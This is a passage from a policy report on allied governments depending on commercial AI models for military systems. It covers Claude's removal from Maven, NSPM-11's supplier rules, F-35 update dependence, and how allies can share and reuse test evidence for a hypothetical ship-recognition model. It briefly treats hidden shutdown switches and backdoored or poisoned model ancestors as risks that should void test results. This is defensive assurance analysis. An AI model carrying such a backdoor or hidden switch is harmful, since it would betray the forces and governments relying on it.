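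Even less is public about retesting. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. He gave no error rates or comparison of the models on the same tasks. The Pentagon presumably tested the new models before approving them, as it had tested each version of Claude, but it has not said which of Maven's earlier tests it repeated.

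Users' preferences are weak evidence, since the small group that tried OpenAI's flattering update liked it too. Even if Claude and its replacement had the same average score, they could make different mistakes, and an analyst who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would not know where to look for the replacement's mistakes. In some measured updates, the new version got many questions wrong that the old one had got right. Those updates all stayed within one developer's family of models, while Maven switched to another developer's model. The Pentagon also wants the forces to have new models within 30 days of release, so changes of this size may become routine.

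If Claude's replacement failed at some task, the Pentagon would find it difficult to go back to Claude. It might still have the old files, but its own exclusion order would be an obstacle to using them. Michael called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake, and his answer is to have several available. That provides a fallback, but only for tasks on which the Pentagon has tested the fallback model.

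### Did NATO's Maven use Claude?

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre has named Mistral's and Meta's models as examples of those its version supports. Public information does not clearly show whether that version ever supported Claude, or whether it has since received the OpenAI and xAI models that the Pentagon now uses.

NATO could have lost Claude anyway. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February barred every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Palantir is one, so if the ban had held, it could not have bought Claude for NATO's Maven or for Poland's. The government later conceded in court that no law gave Hegseth the power to impose this wider ban. But for about a month, until Lin suspended the ban, an American order to American contractors could have removed a model from a system that NATO had bought for itself. Because NATO controls its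 own servers and software revisions, it could have kept an existing copy running, but it might not have had the right to a new one.

### Whose approval does NSPM-11 require?

Three months after the designation, the White House extended the Pentagon's concern to all suppliers. NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, requires US national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system without the federal government's "knowledge and approval".

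The memorandum binds the agencies and applies to suppliers through "contractual clauses or other means". It is not quite clear whether a supplier may disable a system with prior approval. The memorandum's approval wording seems to cover only modifications, so suppliers should not be able to disable a system at all. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a looser rule, under which they could do so with prior approval.

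Because the rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, it is hard to reconcile with hosted services. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always stop running it, whatever it has promised. It cannot do this to a copy on a government network. Agencies can grant exceptions to the policy for up to a year. The penalty for repeatedly breaking it is the loss of contracts, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the "backstop". But ending a contract would not restore a service that the supplier had switched off, so the choice of hosting arrangement probably protects American forces better than the clause does.

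The memorandum gives allies very little protection against changes to a model they depend on. It covers systems that American forces depend on, and only the US government can approve a change. It mentions allies only once, in an instruction to develop a strategy for working with them on threats from foreign AI. It also says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Suppose again that state A is the United States, and that the integrator offers new weights that identify large steel ships better but small wooden boats worse. American testers see few wooden boats, so their average accuracy score improves and Washington approves the update. The supplier has followed the rule, but state B, where half the traffic is small wooden boats, gets a worse system. State B can refuse the new weights for its aircraft, but it could not refuse them for its headquarters if the headquarters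 used Shipwatch through an account on an American network.

The rule could also delay a change that state B wants. If state B asks the integrator to correct the model's fault with wooden boats, and American crews rely on the same model, the integrator may need Washington's approval. The rule does not define "materially", so the integrator might ask for approval even for a small correction.

The memorandum also restricts companies and adversaries, but not the US government. Washington ordered Claude off its networks without claiming that the model performed badly, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". A future order could likewise remove Shipwatch's base model even if it performed well, and state B would have no formal say.

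State B's protection depends on what it holds and what it has negotiated. Its contract could require notice before any change and the right to keep the old version in service. It could also give state B a complete copy of the model's files, under a licence that stays valid if the supplier has a dispute with another government. American export controls might limit some of these terms, so state B should settle the terms before it builds its patrols around the system.

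### The F-35 comparison

Air forces that fly the F-35, an American fighter, have dealt with a similar dependence for years. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, supplies software updates through a Pentagon programme office. The aircraft also needs mission data files, which describe the radars and missiles it may meet so that its sensors can identify them. Engineers prepare many of the allies' files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Britain and Australia have shared one laboratory and Norway and Italy another.

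In March 2025, when some Europeans worried that Washington could disable their F-35s remotely, the programme office said that the aircraft has no kill switch. As with Claude, that assurance covers only the copy already delivered. An F-35 with last year's mission data still flies, but it may fail to recognise a radar that an opponent has changed since. A government that wanted to weaken an ally's fleet could stop sending new data. That same month, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, which showed that it was willing to withhold wartime information.

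Technical problems can also delay updates, even when allies have no political dispute. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. Deliveries resumed a year later with an incomplete version of the software, and allies that had ordered the aircraft had to wait too.

Israel negotiated the right to add its own electronic systems and software to its F-35s, which gave it more independence than most buyers. An ally buying an AI model can negotiate for similar rights before it signs, but it will have much less leverage afterwards.

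The comparison is imperfect because a model is easier to keep running than a fighter but harder to correct. A state can copy a model's weights and run them for decades without spare parts, whereas a grounded fighter may need a component that only the manufacturer makes. But an engineer can add one radar to a fighter's mission data file and check that entry. Shipwatch's weights have no separate entry for a wooden boat, so to correct an error about wooden boats, State B would have to train the model further and then find out what else had changed.

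### European alternatives

France has gone furthest in building its own systems. Athea, a joint venture of the French companies Thales and Atos, supplies the defence ministry with Artemis.IA, a platform for combining and analysing military data. In January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. If both work as planned, a French official can refuse an update or restore an old version without asking the US government.

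This kind of independence is slow and expensive to build. France's domestic intelligence agency turned to Palantir in 2016 because it needed a system quickly and no French product was ready. A French system also solves the problem mainly for France. If Germany adopted it, the French government would hold the power of approval, and German officials would need the same clauses on notice, refusal and old versions as with an American supplier.

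NATO has chosen to run an American platform, Palantir's Maven, on its own servers. Palantir says it cannot shut that system off. If so, NATO is in much the same position as the Pentagon is with Claude Gov. NATO can exchange one company's model for another's because its version of Maven accepts both European and American models. Replacing Palantir would be much harder because its software connects the models to the data and to all the applications that military users have built.

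State B can test some of these assurances. It could disconnect Shipwatch from the integrator's network for a month, set the system's clock a year ahead to expose an expiring licence, and reinstall the previous version from its own copies. If the old version no longer starts, state B would learn this during an exercise rather than in a real operation. These tests could still miss a switch triggered by a secret signal.

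## Can one ally rely on another's test results?

State B can disconnect an aircraft from the network without help, but measuring how often Shipwatch mistakes a ferry for a warship takes far more work, because experts have to identify the ships in thousands of photographs. State A has already done this for its own version, so state B has good reason to ask for the results.

### Why allies want to share evidence

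Sharing test results saves money and can also produce better evidence. Suppose ten allies use the same configuration of Shipwatch, and each tests it on 3,000 photographs without finding a false warship label. Each ally can be 95% confident from its own test that the false-label rate is at most 0.1%. Pooling the results gives 30,000 clean trials and lowers the bound to 0.01%. But the lower bound applies to the average rate across all ten states' waters. In the worst case, every error would come from one state's waters, and the bound for that state would still be 0.1%. Pooling therefore helps most when the allies see similar traffic.

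Relying on an ally's test results also saves time. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) generally aims to get new products into service within 24 months, and to finish testing and integration within 12 months of finding a candidate. Even that may be slow for some systems. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, said that drone tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025, according to Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool for nations* (2026). An ally that repeats every test may finish after the product is out of date.

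Joint operations are the third reason. If state A's coastal stations and state B's aircraft report to one headquarters, an officer there will see the word "warship" from both. The officer needs to know how often each source is wrong, with both error rates measured the same way.

The main danger is that every ally will miss the same faults. If state A's test photographs include no fishing boats at night, ten allies that rely on them will all miss a fault that any one of them might have found by testing the model itself. Each ally should therefore spend some of the effort it saves on tests that nobody else has run.

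### What has to match?

State A's result is useful to state B if the configuration, the conditions of use and the acceptance threshold match, or if state B can correct for the differences. State B also has to trust the tester.

The conditions include how common each kind of ship is. Suppose that in both states' waters, Shipwatch recognises 95% of warships and labels one civilian ship in 1,000 as a warship. Near state A's naval base, 20% of ships are warships. Out of 10,000 ships there, Shipwatch correctly labels 1,900 warships and wrongly labels 8 civilian ships, so about one warship label in 240 is false. In state B's waters, only 1% of ships are warships. Out of 10,000 ships there, Shipwatch correctly labels 95 warships and wrongly labels about 10 civilian ships, so nearly one warship label in ten is false. State B's crews should therefore trust a warship label much less than state A's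 crews do, even though Shipwatch has the same error rates in both places.

A bare "pass" is of little use when two states have different thresholds. Suppose state B will accept a false warship label in at most 0.05% of photographs. State A's 3,000 clean photographs support a bound of only 0.1%, so they do not meet state B's threshold even if state A passed the model. If state B knows the count, it can work out that it needs 3,000 more clean photographs from its own tests. With the same configuration and similar traffic, the 6,000 together would give a bound of 0.05%.

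State B can partly check state A's honesty with little effort. It picks 30 of state A's photographs at random, runs them through the same model files with settings that give repeatable answers, and compares the answers with state A's records. Like spot checks on a training run, this would probably expose widespread errors in the records. It would not reveal whether state A's experts had identified the ships correctly, or whether the ministry had concealed an earlier test that went badly.

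### Which results survive state B's adapter?

To isolate the effect of the adapter, suppose state B installs exactly the files that state A tested and then adds its adapter as a separate file. How much of state A's evidence still holds depends on when the adapter is active:

| State A's result | Adapter always on | Adapter on only for infrared pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's files have the approved hashes | Holds | Holds |
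| Crews never see a label outside the list of 40 vessel types | Holds | Holds |
| The search program returns the right record for a hull number | Holds | Holds |
| 94% of daylight photographs from state A's waters get the right label | Needs new tests | Holds for such photographs |
| No false warship label in 3,000 daylight photographs | Needs new tests | Holds for such photographs |
| Coastal operators caught most false labels in an exercise | Needs a new exercise | Doubtful, because aircrews work differently |
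| Accuracy on infrared pictures | State A has no result | State A has no result |

The third result covers only the search. If the adapter makes Shipwatch misread a hull number, the program will correctly look up the misread number and return the wrong ship's record.

Limiting the adapter to infrared pictures requires a program that identifies the camera, which state B also has to test. If the program mistook a daylight camera for an infrared one, it would apply the adapter to daylight pictures, and state A's daylight results would no longer apply to them. Because the real aircraft carries 4-bit weights, state B would also need paired runs on it before using either of the two daylight results.

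### How much access do testers need?

State B can make better use of state A's evidence if it can also examine the model and its training data. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Freeman and Wach (2023) propose that testers need fewer samples if they have the model itself, fewer still if they also have the training algorithm and data, and even fewer with engineering models of the whole system. A ministry could then compare the price of the rights to these materials with the cost of extra tests.

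This is plausible but unproven, because the paper sets out a framework and does not measure the saving. Its pilot scenarios used an object detector called YOLO to track footballers and vehicles as stand-ins for friends and enemies. Freeman and Wach did not know what testing YOLO had undergone before they acquired it, so they concluded they had to test it further for the new task. State B would be in the same position if it received Shipwatch without state A's test records.

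Access to the training data can reveal that an earlier test result overstates a model's accuracy. Suppose 500 of state A's 2,000 test photographs were also in the integrator's training set, and Shipwatch got 99% of those right. It got 1,880 right overall (94%), so it got 1,385 of the other 1,500 right, or 92.3%. On unfamiliar photographs, state B should expect accuracy closer to 92.3% than to 94%. A tester who can only query the model would probably never learn about the overlap.

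Freeman and Wach also describe a way to combine evidence from different stages of testing. An engineer starts with an earlier estimate, decides how many trials it is worth, and adds the new trials. Suppose state B tests its adapter on 200 infrared pictures and Shipwatch gets 160 right. If state B treats state A's 94% as worth *N* trials, then

combined estimate = (0.94 × *N* + 160) / (*N* + 200)

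| Weight given to state A's result (*N*) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 100 | 84.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% |

At full weight, state A's results on daylight photographs almost hide the poor results from the infrared camera. The formula doesn't determine which weight state B should choose. *N* should be close to zero for infrared pictures, but a high weight may be reasonable for daylight pictures taken in similar waters with the adapter off.

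If state B can also query state A's 16-bit version, it can replace some of this judgement with measurement by testing both versions on the same labelled daylight photographs. Suppose the 4-bit version is right on 97% of the photographs that state A's version gets right, and on 30% of those that state A's version gets wrong. The 4-bit version's estimated accuracy is then 0.94 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.30, or 93%.

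### How do existing agreements handle versions?

NATO governments already inspect suppliers for one another. Under a standardisation agreement called STANAG 4107, a state that buys defence equipment abroad can ask the supplier's government to carry out quality assurance. NATO (2025) issued the 14th edition on 4 June 2025. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, in *246.406 Foreign governments*, American agencies must follow the agreement when they ask an ally for this service, although the United States ratified it with reservations. Only NATO nations and agencies can use the mutual service, but NATO recommends the same process for separate arrangements with other countries.

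Inspectors check whether the supplier meets the contract's quality requirements, concentrating on those that pose a risk to the buyer or that the buyer's law demands. State A's inspector could check full records of the fine-tuning data if state B's contract required them, but would have little reason to look if the contract did not mention training data. If state B received Shipwatch from state A without a contract of its own, the inspector would have no requirements from state B to check.

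Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, is stricter about versions. A laboratory tests one version of a product against written security requirements, and a national body certifies that version. About 30 countries recognise these certificates, though generally only up to a modest level of scrutiny. When the developer changes the product, it writes an analysis of how the change affects security. The national body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, but a major one needs a new evaluation, which can reuse some of the earlier work.

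Correcting a spelling mistake in Shipwatch would be a minor change. New weights would be hard to classify because the integrator cannot work out their effects by reading the code. The scheme also tests security rather than accuracy, so a laboratory might confirm that an intruder cannot replace the weights, but not that the model can distinguish a ferry from a frigate.

Organisations can also reuse one another's security assessments. Before a system runs on an American military network, an official has to accept its security risks and authorise it. Under a practice called reciprocity, a second organisation can use the existing evidence instead of repeating the tests, but its own official still has to decide whether the risks are acceptable on its network. Significant changes to the system normally reopen the assessment. NATO's accreditation of Maven for its classified network is a comparable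 security decision and does not show how accurate Maven's models are.

None of these arrangements would cover a retrained model without changes:

| Arrangement | What limits the result to a version? | What would it need for a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4107 | The buyer's contract | A contract that lists approved weights by hash and treats each new set as a new delivery; inspectors who understand training records |
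| Common Criteria | The version named in the certificate | Requirements for accuracy, and a measured limit on changed answers to separate minor changes from major ones |
| Security authorisation | The system that the official approved | Hashes of the weights in the approved configuration, and performance tests alongside the security tests |

### What have allies put into practice?

NATO has promised common AI certification for years. Its 2021 AI strategy committed allies to testing AI within defined uses throughout its life, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". In October 2022, defence ministers endorsed a Data and AI Review Board made up of experts nominated by member states. The board began work on a certification standard on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected the standard to be ready by the end of that year.

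There is no clear public sign that the board finished the standard. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion. Even a finished standard might not help state B much. The board's founding document describes a process standard, which would cover how an organisation develops AI but not necessarily how often a particular model is right. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it, but member states could choose whether to use it.

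NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 added a plan for an alliance-wide system of AI testing. The system would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, which had 182 such centres by March 2024. But NATO still had to work out which testing and certification practices to recommend.

The most practical work is on counter-drone systems, many of which contain software that combines sensor data and automates decisions. Six countries (Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden) agreed in June 2025 to set up shared test sites called Innovation Ranges. The first full testing campaign took place in Latvia in March 2026 with 17 companies, and Defense News reported plans for another 18 in May. Observers from the other ranges attend each test to keep the methods consistent, according to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge*.

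NATO plans to award badges to products that have been through such tests. A badge would rate a system from one to ten in each scenario, such as protecting a convoy, and buyers in every member state could read the ratings the same way. The badge is not a formal certificate. UK Defence Journal compares it to Common Criteria because it would offer independent assurance about a product but no guarantee.

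For a state with its own waters and limits, a score of eight out of ten is less useful than the counts behind it. The badge would apply to the configuration that NATO tested. It might remain valid after minor updates, but significant ones would require a retest, and member states were still negotiating how to distinguish the two. UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter-drone problem* warns that a system badged in September could be meaningfully different by December. NATO wants a testing campaign about every six weeks. If a company updated its product as often as drone tactics changed in Ukraine, it would release two or three versions between campaigns.

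Officials expected a first badge pilot in September 2026, but NATO's timeline from the end of November lists no award. *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that NATO did open its counter-drone marketplace on 5 November, with 16 systems from five companies. Member states can buy from it without another tender, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026). There is also a €3.1 million fund for testing. In May, Palestini described common funding that would let a state try a system before buying it, for example by leasing it for a month or two. So even in NATO's fastest scheme, buyers may still want to run their own tests.

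| Work | Published plan | Known practice by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and AI Review Board | A certification standard by the end of 2023 | The board started work; no public sign of a finished standard |
| Alliance-wide AI testing | A network that uses DIANA's test centres | The centres exist; no public rule for accepting one another's AI results |
| Innovation Ranges | Shared tests of new products | Testing campaigns in Latvia since March 2026 |
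| Innovation badge | A common rating for tested configurations | No award in NATO's timeline |
| Counter-drone marketplace | Fast purchases of tested systems | Open since 5 November 2026 |
| AUKUS | Joint development and use of AI | Trials with shared models in 2023 and 2025; no public rule for accepting one another's AI results |

The AUKUS partners have the most experience of exchanging models, but their 2023 trial shows why an acceptance rule would be hard to write. They retrained models during flight, and nobody could have tested the retrained versions before take-off. The partners would therefore have to agree in advance on the training procedure, the permitted changes and an automatic check before the aircraft uses the new weights.

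Wider diplomatic efforts, such as the summits on responsible military AI, have mostly produced principles. Goussac and Boulanin found that states are working out on their own how to apply these principles in procurement, without shared lessons or a common vocabulary. Two states could even measure "accuracy" differently. If state A counts correct photographs and state B counts correctly identified ships, a ferry that appears in 50 photographs counts 50 times in A's test and once in B's.

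### What gets in the way?

State A's test photographs may be classified because they reveal how far its cameras can see. In that case, it could send state B the number of right and wrong answers for each type of vessel instead. State B could then adjust the result to the mix of vessels in its own waters, which it cannot do with an overall average. But the counts can be sensitive too, because an opponent could exploit the knowledge that Shipwatch misses half the patrol boats of a certain class. State A might therefore release the full table to only a few allies. Where even that is too risky, a proof that keeps the counts secret could confirm that the model met an agreed limit.

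Contracts can block sharing even when both governments want it. If the integrator's terms treat test results as confidential, state A may need permission to send them to state B, and a supplier has little reason to publicise its product's failures. Goussac and Boulanin identify the contract stage as a critical opportunity because it determines what a supplier must deliver and prove. State A should therefore obtain the right to share results with named allies before it signs.

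Some allies have many more AI specialists than others. STANAG 4107 requires competent inspectors, and governments must plan for cases where an inspector does not know the industry's methods. No similar rule ensures that the state receiving a test report can judge it. A small ministry might not notice that 3,000 photographs show only 30 ships. It could borrow an expert from a third ally, preferably one that did not help build or test the system.

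Legal duties also differ. State B can use state A's measurements in its own weapons review, but it has to reach its own conclusion. Allies' policies may be moving apart too. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says European allies had assumed that AI weapons from the United States would keep following the principles the allies had agreed on. It argues that Washington now puts speed first, while Europeans care more about safe and accountable use. If that is right, a European ministry should be more cautious about an American approval than about American measurements, which it can compare with its own limits.

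### A minimum package of evidence

State A could send the following package when it shares Shipwatch. The last column covers STANAG 4107, Common Criteria, security authorisations and NATO's planned badge. "In part" means at least one of them has a similar requirement, though not necessarily for AI models.

| Part of the package | Does a current agreement require it? |
|---|---|
| The full configuration, with a hash for every file | In part: Common Criteria and the badge apply to a particular version |
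| A signed adaptation history, with gaps marked "unknown" | No |
| The test conditions: waters, cameras, light, mix of ships, and how the testers chose the photographs | In part: the badge gives ratings by scenario |
| Right and wrong answers for each type of vessel, and every serious error | No |
| The limits that the testers set beforehand | In part: Common Criteria starts from written security requirements |
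| Who ran the tests, who paid, and who observed | In part: Common Criteria uses approved laboratories, and NATO's ranges use observers |
| About 200 unclassified photographs, with the tested version's answers | No |
| Expiry conditions | In part: Common Criteria certificates have a time limit |
| A duty to report changes and faults | In part: some Common Criteria schemes require reports of security flaws, but not of lower accuracy |
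| The right to retest the model and share the results with named allies | No |

State B can quickly check the installation by running the aircraft's model on the 200 photographs and comparing its answers with state A's. A few differences may come from rounding or from the 4-bit weights, but many would suggest that somebody loaded the wrong file or changed a setting. State B should not use these photographs to measure accuracy, because the integrator could train later versions on them.

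State A's results should expire for state B when any of these things happens:

- A hash, a written instruction or the inference software changes.
- State B starts using a new camera, moves to different waters or gives Shipwatch a new task.
- The share of "unknown" answers leaves an agreed range.
- Somebody discovers poisoned data or a backdoor in any of the model's ancestors.
- Twelve months pass without a new test.

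Expiry would suspend the claims that depend on the changed part until state B had checked them, but it would not have to ground the aircraft. Meanwhile, a commander could restore the old version or have an officer confirm every warship label. The twelve-month limit is only a starting point for negotiation, and a system that faces fast-changing drones would need a much shorter one.

The integrator should notify both states directly, for instance 30 days before a planned change and within 72 hours of finding a serious fault. If the integrator had 30 days to tell state A about a fault, and state A then had another 30 days to tell state B, state B's crews could rely on invalid results for two months. The duty to notify should also apply to state B, because any fault its infrared tests revealed in the shared weights would also be present in state A's coastal stations.

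The two ministries could agree to all of this without waiting for NATO. But they would also need matching terms in the integrator's contract, because the integrator is the first to know when it has changed the weights.
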